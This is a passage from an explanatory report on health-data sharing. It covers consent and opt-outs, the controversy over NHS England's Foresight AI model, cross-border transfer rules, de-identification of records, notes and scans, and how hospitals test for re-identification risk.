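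The Common Rule also allows broad consent for storing and reusing identifiable data, but few institutions have adopted it. One reason is that if a patient refuses broad consent, an institutional review board can't later waive consent for the same use. A hospital that never asks keeps the option of a waiver, which seems to create a perverse incentive not to find out what patients want.

### What an opt-out can undo

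An opt-out lets researchers use records unless the patient objects. It produces much more complete data than consent, but patients can object only if they know about the opt-out.

England has two opt-outs. The national data opt-out, which patients can set in the NHS App, covers confidential information used for research and planning. The Type 1 opt-out, which patients register with their GP practice, stops their records from leaving the practice for these purposes. The European Health Data Space will have its own opt-out when its system for reusing health records starts, in 2029 for most data. EP PerMed's *TEHDAS2 Guidelines to Support the Practical Implementation* lists a guideline for the national bodies that will have to run this opt-out.

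| Opt-out | What it stops | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| National data opt-out (England) | Future releases of confidential patient information for research and planning | Data classed as anonymised, releases that the law requires, studies the patient agreed to join, and data already released |
| Type 1 opt-out (England) | Collection of the GP record by NHS England for purposes beyond care | Hospital records |
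| European Health Data Space | Use of identifiable records under permits issued after the objection | Permits issued earlier, and some public-interest uses if national law allows them |

medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for medical confidentiality, complains in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) that NHS England's register describes many coded datasets as anonymised, relying on a regulator's code from 2012. If the group is right that these are still personal data, the exception for anonymised data may be allowing the use of records from patients who opted out.

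The Type 1 opt-out blocks GP data even from a study that the patient has explicitly agreed to join, according to NHS England's *GPES Data for Consented Research Data Provision Notice* (2026). Someone who objected years ago and later volunteered would have to withdraw the objection before the study could receive their GP data.

Once a study's analysis has used a person's data, it is too late for that person to object. In its advice on a study of deaths among former professional footballers, NHS England's Advisory Group for Data wanted the leaflet for players to state when it would be too late to object (*AGD minutes 5th June 2025*, 2025).

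### Foresight

In 2020 the NHS began collecting coded GP records from across England under a legal direction that allowed their use for COVID-19 purposes only (NHS England, *GP Data for Consented Research service*). NHS Digital, which then managed national health data, shared these and other records with a group of universities studying COVID-19 and heart disease. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that acts as the national institute for health data science, led the programme.

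In December 2023 the programme approved a project to build a model called Foresight. It learns to predict the next event in a patient's history, such as a diagnosis, prescription or admission, much as a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. According to HDR UK's register entry, *CCU078*, the project would model patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic" and produce a single model for all diseases, which could screen for people at high risk and simulate drug trials.

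Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the Foresight AI model inside NHS England's secure data environment. The data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The events included hospital admissions, vaccinations and deaths, and the register entry also lists mental health and maternity data. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the records or the model.

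The universities announced the project in May 2025. The joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) then protested that nobody had told it that pandemic GP data were training an AI model, even though GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records. The committee asked NHS England to stop the processing and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that NHS England agreed to a pause while its data protection officer reviewed the project.

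NHS England stressed that the data were de-identified, that only approved researchers could use them, and that neither the data nor the model left the environment. Members of the public had also helped to approve and shape the work. In the written answer *NHS: Databases*, the health minister Merron (2025) said that independent advisers had reviewed the data-sharing agreement eight times and that a panel of GPs' representatives had advised on it twice. Each project then needed approval from the programme's board and from the board's NHS representative.

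These dates support part of the critics' case. The last of the eight reviews took place in November 2022 and the GP panel last advised in July 2021, so neither the reviewers nor the panel could have considered a project that began in December 2023. The advisers had approved an agreement for COVID-19 research in general, and the programme's board then decided whether Foresight fell within it.

medConfidential took a complaint to the Information Commissioner in July 2025. It argued that Foresight should have gone to the independent advisers in its own right, and that the records were personal data despite the coding. A woman who has given birth three times, for instance, probably has a unique set of delivery dates, and anyone who knows them could find the rest of her history. The group also pointed out that NHS England had not applied the national opt-out. It accepted that this was legitimate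 for pandemic work but asked what followed if Foresight was something else.

The point about delivery dates is strong, given how data protection authorities now assess anonymity. medConfidential is less convincing when it suggests that HDR UK made the decisions alone, because according to Merron the project could not have gone ahead without NHS England's representative.

The only account of the Commissioner's conclusions comes from the campaign group medConfidential. According to its *The Adolescent Health Study*, the Commissioner found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the responsible data controller, and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. The group also says the Commissioner found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. The Commissioner does not appear to have published a report, and the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the ICO withheld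 some of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight.

In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint. According to passages quoted by medConfidential, they had trained several versions of the model, one of them on the full data, and had begun measuring how well it predicted COVID-19 outcomes. They had not yet asked to take any results out of the environment when NHS England suspended their access, so nobody outside has been able to check the results behind the claims made for Foresight in 2025. The project was still paused, and medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says that the team has not submitted it for approval.

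Meanwhile, the government issued directions in February 2026 that let NHS England also pass the pandemic GP data to approved studies whose participants have given explicit consent. medConfidential (2026) calls this a broken promise, because the NHS collected the data for the pandemic alone. But the change covers only people who consented to take part in a study, so it would not authorise Foresight, whose 57 million patients were not asked for consent.

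GPs' representatives have supported some research on these records, including the extension of OpenSAFELY, a platform built for COVID-19 research, to other subjects. According to Pulse, their reasons were that GP data stay in the systems of the companies that store them for practices, GPs remain responsible for the data, and the platform is unusually open about how people use it. The evidence suggests they objected to Foresight mainly because nobody had consulted them.

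### Purpose drift and commercial models

Purpose drift happens when data that people gave for one purpose gradually come to serve another. Critics say Foresight drifted from COVID-19 research to general prediction, although it stayed in public hands. Training a commercial general model on patient data is a bigger step. *TWICE* (2026), a paper on simulating intensive-care patients, describes one such model, CoMET, which was trained on the records of 118 million patients who had gone to hospital for treatment. The records came from Epic Cosmos, a database run by the records supplier Epic that pools data from 310 health systems.

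In the US, a hospital can de-identify records without asking patients, and HIPAA does not limit what the records are then used for. In the EU, the presumption of compatibility covers research by companies as well as universities, provided that it is genuine research. If a company then turns a research model into a product and still needs personal data to do so, the presumption no longer applies, and the EDPB requires a compatibility test for the new purpose.

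The best argument for allowing such models is their breadth. A patient with a rare disease may have only a few hundred counterparts in a country, so a model that learns from everyone could help people whom single-hospital models don't cover. Asking 118 million people for consent is impractical, and those who answered would differ from those who didn't. Companies also have the money, as universities rarely do, to take a model through regulation and maintain it in hospitals. We already accept that drug companies profit from medical research, so profit by itself is a weak reason to refuse.

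The best argument against this is that people cannot give or refuse permission for a purpose the developer has not chosen. A model that predicts every disease could help doctors decide whom to screen, but it could also help insurers decide whom to avoid. Once a company holds the weights, a hospital that approved one use may have little control over later ones. People who feel deceived may also opt out of all data sharing, including for research they would have supported. The RCGP's chair raised this concern about Foresight, warning that a loss of trust would undermine any benefit from AI.

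The disagreement is largely about whether someone can still refuse a particular use after training. medConfidential proposes that researchers test large models inside the secure environment and take out only findings, such as which patients benefit from a drug. That would keep control with the data holder, but doctors couldn't easily use the model at the bedside. A compromise is to let the model leave for one named use and require a new approval for any other. This would be slower, and would work only if the data holder could enforce the limit.

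### Claims made by groups

Individual consent can fail to protect a whole community from harm. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to Arizona State University researchers, believing it was for diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins, and the work on origins conflicted with the tribe's own account of where it came from. Removing names would not have prevented the harm, because the findings were about the Havasupai as a people. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the samples.

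Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about themselves, their lands and their cultures. First Nations in Canada express it as ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP). In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). They were partly a response to the open-data movement, whose principles cover how easily people can find and reuse data but not who has the authority to permit reuse.

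American ethics boards are poorly placed to deal with such claims because the Common Rule bars them from counting the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among a study's risks. But the rule leaves tribal laws in force, and a tribe can require its own approval. The Navajo Nation, for example, adopted a moratorium on genetic research in 2002.

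Collective control also has problems. Members of a group disagree, many live far from its governing body, and a veto may override an individual who wants to take part. Vetoes may also leave models with even less data on people already under-represented in the datasets. Supporters reply that communities are more willing to contribute when they can set terms. This seems plausible, but a repository would have to record those terms and pass them on with every copy.

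### Sending data abroad

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area, even when the holder has a sound legal ground for sharing. Transfers are simplest to countries that the European Commission has recognised as giving adequate protection. The UK is one, and the Commission renewed its status in December 2025.

For the United States, the EU recognises data protection as adequate only at organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. Membership is open mainly to businesses under the Federal Trade Commission's authority, which leaves out many universities and non-profit hospitals. A European hospital sending data to one of them will usually sign the European Commission's standard contractual clauses. It must also assess whether the recipient can comply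 with those clauses under US law, including surveillance law.

Certification may offer another way to transfer data abroad. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that in April 2026 the Board recognised the Europrivacy certification as a transfer tool, the first seal it had recognised for this purpose. Recipients outside Europe that are not subject to the GDPR can apply for it. Explicit consent can also justify a transfer, but it is meant for occasional transfers and is a poor basis for a repository with thousands of foreign users. The SRB ruling leaves open whether the transfer rules apply when coded data are personal for the European sender but anonymous for the recipient abroad.

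The United States had few limits of this kind until April 2025, when it introduced two. The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive personal data, which took effect on 8 April, restricts deals that would give certain countries, or people and firms tied to them, access to Americans' data. As issued, it names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It applies to human genomes from more than 100 people and health data on more than 10,000. Duties to vet partners and carry out audits followed in October 2025.

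Unlike HIPAA, this rule covers de-identified data. A hospital with a file on 30,000 patients, de-identified under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, could still be barred from selling it to a Chinese company. If it sold the file to a buyer in another foreign country, the contract would have to forbid resale to the named countries.

However, the rule is aimed at commercial dealings. It excludes data already public in unrestricted, open-access repositories, and it exempts work done under federal grants and much clinical-trial activity. Sharing between researchers without payment or other benefit in return generally falls outside it too. Licensing a dataset to a vetted laboratory in Shanghai for a fee may therefore be illegal, even though anyone there can download a similar one that is already public.

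The National Institutes of Health (NIH) went further for its own archives. Since 4 April 2025 it has refused institutions in the same six countries access to its controlled-access repositories, which hold genomes and other sensitive data, regardless of payment or the purpose of the research. The policy is easy to apply and removes one route by which a foreign government could obtain the data, but it also shuts out academics who broke no rule.

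## Removing identifiers from records, notes and images

A hospital that is allowed to share its records must still decide what to remove from them. Names in a table are easy to delete because they have their own column. Identifiers are harder to remove from a doctor's letter, where a name can appear anywhere, and from a head scan, which includes the patient's face.

### Tables

The simplest step is to leave fields out. TEHDAS2, a European project that writes guidance for the European Health Data Space, recommends that the bodies granting access limit the data to the scope and level of detail an application needs. For example, a study of blood-pressure drugs probably doesn't need patients' religion.

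Codes then replace record numbers. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that MIMIC's look-up tables assign each patient and each hospital stay a random number, so nobody can calculate the original number from the code. The team also left out everyone on a list of patients who need extra protection. TEHDAS2 prefers codes that the holder can reverse, so that the holder can act on a later opt-out or tell someone about a serious finding.

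Dates are harder to de-identify. MIMIC shifts each patient's dates by a whole number of days, which preserves the time of day and the intervals between events. But the shift changes the day of the week unless it is a multiple of seven days, and researchers need the day of the week to study whether patients admitted at weekends do worse.

MIMIC shifts each patient's dates and links one shifted year to a three-year window, so researchers know roughly when the patient was treated. In an example from MIMIC's documentation, a patient's year 2153 stands for 2008, 2009 or 2010, so an admission in 2154 took place between 2009 and 2011. Researchers can compare care a decade apart but can't tell what changed in the month after a new guideline. MIMIC also lists everyone over 89 as 91. Johnson and colleagues note that it omits any death more than a year after the patient's last discharge, so researchers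 can't use it to study five-year survival after discharge.

### k-anonymity, worked on seven patients

After direct identifiers are removed, some of the remaining fields, called quasi-identifiers, can still single people out in combination. The usual remedy is k-anonymity, which requires every combination of quasi-identifier values in a table to be shared by at least k records. *Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* describes two methods for achieving this: generalisation, which groups similar values, and suppression, which deletes values or records.

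Take seven invented patients.

| Name | Age | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 52 | F | 02139 | Hepatitis C |
| Baker | 55 | F | 02141 | Hepatitis C |
| Chen | 58 | F | 02138 | Hepatitis C |
| Diaz | 63 | M | 02114 | Pneumonia |
| Evans | 66 | M | 02115 | Heart failure |
| Ford | 69 | M | 02118 | Kidney stones |
| Gray | 24 | M | 02116 | Cystic fibrosis |

Deleting the names leaves seven unique rows, and anyone who knows Baker's age and postcode can find her row. The hospital therefore puts ages into ten-year bands and cuts postcodes to three digits. Three women now share the values "50–59, F, 021" and three men share "60–69, M, 021". Gray is still alone in his band, so the hospital deletes his row. The remaining six rows are 3-anonymous because each has the same values as two others.

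| Age | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | F | 021 | Hepatitis C |
| 50–59 | F | 021 | Hepatitis C |
| 50–59 | F | 021 | Hepatitis C |
| 60–69 | M | 021 | Pneumonia |
| 60–69 | M | 021 | Heart failure |
| 60–69 | M | 021 | Kidney stones |

A colleague who knows that Baker is in the table can't tell which of three rows is hers, but all three list hepatitis C, so the colleague still learns her diagnosis.

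A stricter rule, l-diversity, closes this gap by requiring at least l different values of the sensitive field in every group. The women's group has only one diagnosis, so it fails for any l above 1. The simplest form of the rule is still fairly easy to satisfy without giving useful protection. For example, a group of ten with nine cases of hepatitis C and one of asthma passes with l = 2.

With t-closeness, the mix of diagnoses in each group must be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table. One common distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. Hepatitis C makes up 100% of the women's group and 50% of the table, a difference of 0.5. The other three diagnoses are absent from the group and each make up a sixth of the table, which adds another 0.5. The distance is half of this total, 0.5, so a hospital that had set t at 0.2 would reject the table.

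If the hospital dropped sex and widened the age band to 50–69, all six patients would form one group with four diagnoses, and the distance would be zero. But the table could no longer be used to compare men with women, and the colleague would still learn that Baker has an even chance of having hepatitis C, because half the patients in the table have it.

All three measures depend on which fields the hospital treats as quasi-identifiers. *Patient level dataset to study the effect of COVID-19* describes a released dataset on people with multiple sclerosis that reached k = 60 after its compilers removed geography and grouped ages into bands. They counted only sex and age band as quasi-identifiers and treated conditions such as diabetes and liver disease as sensitive information. A friend may well know about those conditions too, and a search that included them would probably return far fewer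 than 60 people.

Pilgram, Meurers and colleagues (2024), in *The Costs of Anonymization*, scored 70 variables from a German study of 5,217 people with kidney disease to decide which needed protection. They rated each variable on how likely an outsider is to know it, how stable it is and how well it distinguishes people. Six needed protection: age, gender, height, weight, body mass index (BMI) and whether the patient had ever had a kidney biopsy. Those six alone made 98% of the records unique. The team also had to avoid releasing height, weight and BMI together, because anyone could combine the three coarse ranges to work out a narrower one.

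### Clinical notes

Recall and precision measure how well software removes identifiers from clinical notes. Recall is the share of real identifiers the software finds, so low recall means identifiers remain in the notes. Precision is the share of its removals that were identifiers, so low precision means it also deletes clinical text.

Rule-based tools look for patterns, such as phone number formats, and for words on lists of names and places. Trained tools learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. General language models can work from written instructions. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, compared all three kinds on notes from the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC's data. The nursing notes contained 889 identifiers and the discharge summaries 29,023, all realistic fakes. DeidSharp, the last tool in the table, is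 Burkin's own.

| Tool | Nursing notes: recall / precision | Discharge summaries: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| deid (rules and lists) | 97.3% / 72.6% | 92.1% / 95.8% |
| Philter (rules) | 91.5% / 6.7% | 99.4% / 72.5% |
| Stanford/Penn (trained) | 96.1% / 63.6% | 73.8% / 98.3% |
| DeidSharp, language model and patterns | 96.5% / 83.2% | 94.0% / 99.3% |
| DeidSharp, with a trained model added | 98.9% / 54.3% | 95.3% / 95.9% |

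No tool did best on every test. The deid software was developed on these same nursing notes, which gives it an advantage there. Stanford/Penn's poor result on the summaries comes almost entirely from names that Burkin's program had inserted where MIMIC's own cleaning had left a blank, and real names might be easier to detect. Philter removed at least part of nearly every identifier in the summaries but only 83% of the identifiers' characters, so parts of some remained. Because identifiers are rare in nursing notes, the version of DeidSharp with 54% precision removed only 0.57% of the other text, compared with 7.8% for Philter.

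Adding the trained model helped because the two models missed different identifiers. In development tests, the trained model recovered 19 of the 23 place names that the language model had overlooked. When asked to double-check its findings, the language model discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers. MIMIC's team also combined tools, running two algorithms and removing anything that either one flagged.

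De-identification tools also perform worse when they are moved from one hospital to another. Burkin cites a model trained on a standard set of American notes that found 39% of the names in the Boston nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%.

Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested de-identification tools on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the language model with the best balance of recall and precision, found 96.0% of identifiers at 88.3% precision. Stanford's TiDE, which combines rules with a trained model, found 75.9%, though it ran without the list of each patient's known details that it normally uses. TiDE caught every medical record number but fewer than half of the phone numbers, partly because staff write pager codes and extensions in odd formats.

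The language model left in 211 identifiers, 61 of which were local ones such as the hospital's abbreviation or the name of a building. When the researchers named these types in the instructions, the number it missed fell from 61 to 13, but precision dropped from 88% to 81% as the model began to delete clinical text. Adding examples of text to keep restored some of the precision.

A hospital can run such a model on its own machines. Burkin's model runs on one graphics card and takes about 7.5 seconds per discharge summary, so a million summaries would take roughly three months.

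### What a 1% miss rate leaves behind

Suppose a hospital has a million notes with ten identifiers in each and removes the identifiers with 99% recall, slightly better than the best result on the nursing notes above. Of the ten million identifiers, 100,000 would remain, compared with 400,000 at 96% recall. If the misses were random, 99% recall would leave at least one identifier in about 96,000 notes, or nearly one in ten.

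Most of the identifiers that software misses will be harmless alone, such as a stray date, but some will be surnames. The choice of replacement for the identifiers it finds also matters. MIMIC uses three underscores, so a missed name stands out. Other holders insert realistic fake names, a method called "hiding in plain sight", so readers can't easily tell which names are real. This helps only if the fakes are convincing.

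Reading a million notes at one minute each would take one person about ten working years, so checking a sample is more practical. A sample is good at finding faults that repeat, such as a clinic template that puts the patient's phone number in the footer, which staff can then fix in every note at once. It will not find most of the identifiers that the software missed in scattered places. To be about 95% confident that the software misses fewer than one identifier in a thousand, reviewers would have to check 3,000 identifiers and find that it had missed none.

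People also notice identifying details that no list covers, such as "wife of the mayor" or "hurt in the ferry accident". Neither phrase contains a name, but a local reader would know who it meant. But reviewers miss identifiers too. In the Texas study, the language models removed 414 items that the human annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged them all to be genuine identifiers. Re-marking the ten notes with the largest disagreement raised their count from 1,531 identifiers to 1,758. The usual human miss rate is probably lower, because those were the worst notes. Still, published recall figures rely on human marking and may therefore be somewhat too high or too low.

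### Scans

Hospitals store most scans in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. A DICOM file holds the picture and a header, a long list of labelled fields. Some fields, such as the patient's name and date of birth, are easy to find and erase. Free-text fields, where a radiographer may have typed anything, and private fields, whose meaning depends on the scanner's manufacturer, are harder to clean. The header also has ID numbers that link the images of one examination. De-identification software must replace each number with the same new one wherever it appears, or the images will no longer be linked.

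Pei, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge*, report a contest in which ten teams tried to remove fake identifiers planted in scans of 322 patients. Scores ranged from 97.91% to 99.93%, but they were high partly because most of the 581,265 scored actions were easy, such as leaving harmless fields alone. On the 5,816 actions that required removing identifying text from a header, the winning team made errors in 2.4% and the worst team in 23%. In one description, the software deleted the mention of a breast mass but kept an identifying number.

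Some machines, especially ultrasound scanners, also write the patient's name into the image itself. Teams in the contest mostly used software that recognises printed text and blanks it. Mistakes included removing a surname but leaving the first name, and painting over anatomy. The contest had only 15 scored cases of burned-in text, so its results are weak evidence of how reliable these tools are. A hospital with many ultrasound images should probably have somebody check them by eye.

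Raw scanner files can still hold identifiers after de-identification. *De-identification of medical imaging data* describes a format with two headers. If the software cleans only the obvious one, saving the file restores the identifiers from the other. Files made from scans also need checking. *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (Clunie, Flanders and colleagues, 2025) includes radiotherapy plans and tumour outlines in its recommendations for public release.

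A computer can reconstruct a patient's face from a head scan and match it to a photograph. Some tools prevent this by blanking out the face, while mri_reface replaces it with an average one. *Implementation and Validation of Face De‐Identification (de‐facing) in ADNI‐4* reports that a large Alzheimer's study compared four tools on 183 scans and chose mri_reface, mainly because it left the image of the brain unchanged in every scan.

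Removing the face from a brain scan can damage the data. In *Removing facial features from structural MRI images biases visual quality assessment* (2025), Provins, Savary and colleagues had four trained raters judge 185 brain scans with and without faces, and the ratings changed. One likely reason is that eye movement leaves faint streaks in front of the eyes, which raters use as a sign that the brain image may be blurred too. Removing the face removes the streaks. The paper also cites earlier work in which automatic analysis failed on 19% of scans without faces, against 2% of intact ones. Software measures of image quality hardly changed, so the harm depends on the task.

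Researchers studying head and neck cancer may want to examine tissue near the face. *Evaluating the impact of different deface algorithms* describes a commercial tool that masks facial features and is designed to spare the regions needed for research.

### Waveforms and genomes

A hospital can strip the name, date and any device number from the header of an ECG file. The trace may still identify the patient, because the shape of a person's heartbeat is fairly distinctive, and smoothing out that shape would remove what a cardiologist looks for.

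Genomes are especially hard to de-identify, because the variants that make a genome useful also make it unique. For tumour samples, a holder can remove the inherited variants and keep the mutations that arose in the cancer. *Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* warns that the remaining data may still identify someone. Removing inherited variants also makes the data useless for studying inherited disease. k-anonymity doesn't help much either, because hardly any two people match across so many variants. Holders of genomes rely mostly on controlling who can use them.

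### What coarsening costs, and who pays

Kamdje Wabo, Sokolowski and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Anonymization-Induced Clinical Data Quality Loss*, applied k-anonymity to 719,387 hospital stays in Mannheim, using two quasi-identifiers, the diagnosis code and the length of stay. At k = 5, the software masked both fields in 0.77% of stays, but 2,901 of the 7,715 diagnosis codes disappeared from the data because the masked stays were those of people with unusual conditions. At k = 15, the data lost 58% of the codes.

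The software also replaced each length of stay with a typical value for a group of similar stays. The average stay came out 1.8 days too short. Diagnosis appeared to explain 83% of the variation in length of stay, up from 29% in the real data, because the software had reduced the differences between individual patients. The order of diagnoses from shortest to longest stay was largely preserved. The software's report did not warn about the error in the average or the exaggerated effect of diagnosis.

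This was a deliberately harsh test. The researchers altered the same variable they then analysed, and they didn't let the software merge rare codes into broader ones, which would have kept some of these patients in the data. Still, patients with rare diseases are the easiest to re-identify, so the standard method removes them to protect their privacy, even though they are among those who stand to gain most from pooled data.

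K-anonymity removes more data when a dataset has more quasi-identifiers. In a stroke dataset with ten of them, *An Open Source Python Library for Anonymizing Sensitive Data* reports that raising k from 2 to 10 increased the number of fields lost entirely from two to six and the share of deleted records from 10% to 16%. Deleting records can also affect how fairly a model treats individuals. On non-medical data, *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) found that models gave less consistent predictions for similar people as more records were deleted.

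The losses can be small when the holder knows how the data will be used. In the kidney study, Pilgram and colleagues repeated a published analysis on 200 anonymised versions of the data. The confidence intervals overlapped with the originals by more than 90% on average, though that average includes results for unaltered variables. Settings chosen for this analysis, such as keeping BMI in the usual clinical categories, did better than generic settings at the same level of privacy. Tailoring settings this way is harder for a public repository because its future users and their purposes are unknown.

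Software that replaces faces may also work less well for people with unusual faces. In *Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans*, Russell, Rafii and colleagues (2026) tested mri_reface on adults with Down syndrome, whose facial structure differs from that of the older adults used to create the software's average face. It altered brain tissue in 2 of 39 scans, compared with none of 78 in the comparison group. The difference could be due to chance, and a small change of settings fixed both scans. In the other scans, brain measurements barely changed. A hospital would have to check the results to know that the settings needed changing.

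### The records to keep

The EDPB expects a holder to document both the anonymisation and the tests of it, and to keep the documents afterwards. For a mixed release these would include:

- each field removed, coarsened or shifted, and the reason
- the list of quasi-identifiers, with the k reached and the number of records masked
- the name, version and settings of every tool, including the instructions given to a language model
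- recall and precision on a sample of the hospital's own notes, with the kinds of identifier missed
- who reviewed what, and how many images or notes they looked at
- the effect on a few ordinary analyses, run before and after.

People skip the last item most often. Kamdje Wabo and colleagues offer a reporting checklist for it. Users need the results as much as regulators do, because a researcher who doesn't know that rare diagnoses are missing may conclude that the hospital never saw any.

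The EDPB tells holders not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people in them are still identifiable. The table of date shifts, the key to the codes and the examples of missed names should stay inside the hospital, because knowing how the hospital cleaned the data can help someone identify patients.

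## Testing whether patients can still be identified

A hospital can test a cleaned dataset by trying to find its own patients in it. A record is unique if no other person has the same combination of quasi-identifiers. It is linkable if somebody could match it to a source that holds names, such as an electoral register. A known link exists only if somebody has made that match. People often use "re-identified" for all three, although a file can have thousands of unique records, a few hundred linkable ones and no known links.

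### How many records are unique

If a file gives each patient's full date of birth and sex, there are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations over 80 years of births. If the 30,000 residents of a postcode were spread evenly over them, the chance that none of the other 29,999 shared a given person's combination would be (1 − 1/58,400)^29,999, or about 0.60, so about 60% of residents would be unique. If the file gives only year of birth and sex, there are 160 combinations with about 190 residents in each, and practically nobody is unique.

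Real populations are uneven, which changes these two results in opposite directions. Suppose that 10,000 of the residents are students aged 18 to 21. They share only 2,920 combinations of birth date and sex, so about 3% of them are unique, compared with 70% of everyone else. The overall figure falls to 48%. With year of birth alone, an uneven population has some unique people where an even one had none. The postcode may have 250 women aged 35 but only one man aged 98, which is why HIPAA's Safe Harbor method puts everyone over 89 into one group.

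Latanya Sweeney estimated from the 1990 US census that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation with the 2000 census and got about 63%.

Clinical files add further quasi-identifiers, such as admission dates. Suppose that one in ten of the 190 people who share a year of birth and sex went into hospital last year. About 95% of those 19 patients would have an admission date that no one else in the group shares. Removing the day and month of birth therefore does little to prevent identification if the file keeps the exact admission date.

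Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, distinguish records that are unique in the dataset from records that are unique in the wider population. A hospital can count the records that are unique in its dataset by sorting it, but usually has to estimate how many are unique in the population because it doesn't have everyone's details. If the dataset covers a tenth of the region's patients and includes only one 61-year-old man with gout, there may be nine others outside it, so someone who found the record couldn't be sure whose it was.

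Data holders who release only a sample have long relied on the doubt about whether a matching record belongs to the right person. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, showed that this doubt offers less protection than it seems to. They modelled how people's attributes vary together and used the model to estimate the chance that a particular person was unique in the full population. Across 210 populations, the AUC for predicting who was unique ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. They estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. An attacker would still need to know those attributes, so the figure measures uniqueness and gives little indication of how often anyone could link a record to a person.

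### From a unique record to a name

In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers hospital records without names but with postcode, birth date and sex. Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for Cambridge, which gave the same three details for each named voter. Six people on the list shared the birth date of the state's governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only one lived in Weld's postcode, so Sweeney could identify the governor's medical records.

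The match to Weld was correct, but the voter list alone did not prove it. The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones later pointed out that the list left out a large share of the city's residents, and another man with the same details could have been among them. Newspapers had also reported Weld's hospital stay.

A hospital can run this kind of attack on itself before release. *Estimating the re-identification risk of clinical data sets* describes a simulation that starts with a whole population, treats part of it as the released file and counts how many released records match one person with certainty. The resulting true success rate can be used to check the statistical formulas that data holders must use when they don't have the whole population. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* describes a method that needs no real population because it builds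 an artificial one from the file itself. The method then draws an artificial sample and calculates how often a record from that sample would be matched to the right person.

The hospital then needs a limit on the chance of a correct match. Guidance from Ontario's privacy commissioner uses 0.09, or roughly one in eleven. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) applies the same idea to clinical summaries, where the clues are in the sentences. A language model extracts the clues, a program ranks the people in a reference database, and the method produces a shortlist that contains the true patient with a chosen level of confidence. If the shortlist for a summary has only three names, the hospital can redact more or hold the summary back. The guarantee covers only the attacker that the hospital simulated, and someone with a better reference database could identify patients more accurately.

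Testing different versions of a file also shows which fields make people easier to identify. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* describes a program that learned from some days of each person's movement recordings in a US health survey, then tried to recognise the same person on other days. It succeeded for 94.9% of about 4,700 adults when it also had their demographic details, and for 32.0% when those details were only age and sex. Both sets of recordings came from the same survey, whereas a real attacker would need a second recording with a name on it, such as one held by the maker of a fitness tracker.

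### Scans and signals

Some data identify people without any quasi-identifiers because they record distinctive parts of the body, such as the face in a head scan. In a Mayo Clinic experiment in 2019, researchers photographed 84 volunteers who had had head scans, and software matched 70 of them to the right scan. Finding one person among 84 is much easier than among the millions whose photographs are online, but the result is still a good reason to remove faces from scans.

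Chest X-rays can be matched to the same patient even though they do not show the face. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, used the 112,120 images of 30,805 patients in ChestX-ray14 to train a model that judges whether two X-rays come from the same person. It was right for 95.55% of pairs, with an AUC of 0.9940. A match does not reveal the patient's name, but the patient could be identified if somebody has a named X-ray of them, or if a second dataset includes the same patient with less careful redaction.

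Hallaj and colleagues use "pseudo-reidentification" for cases where software can single a person out but still needs an outside source to name them. They list earlier studies that recognised people from ECGs with 91% to 100% accuracy and from continuous glucose monitor data with 86.8% accuracy.

Retinal photographs have caused the most argument. In *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models*, Nebbia, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, capture enough detail to identify a patient. After they adapted one to search retinal photographs, its top match was the right patient for 82.3% of images, apparently in a pool of only about 180 patients. Engelmann and colleagues (2026) replied in the same journal, *npj Digital Medicine*, that near-identical photographs in the test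 set could explain the result. Matching two photographs of an eye taken within a minute of each other is very weak evidence that patients can be identified.

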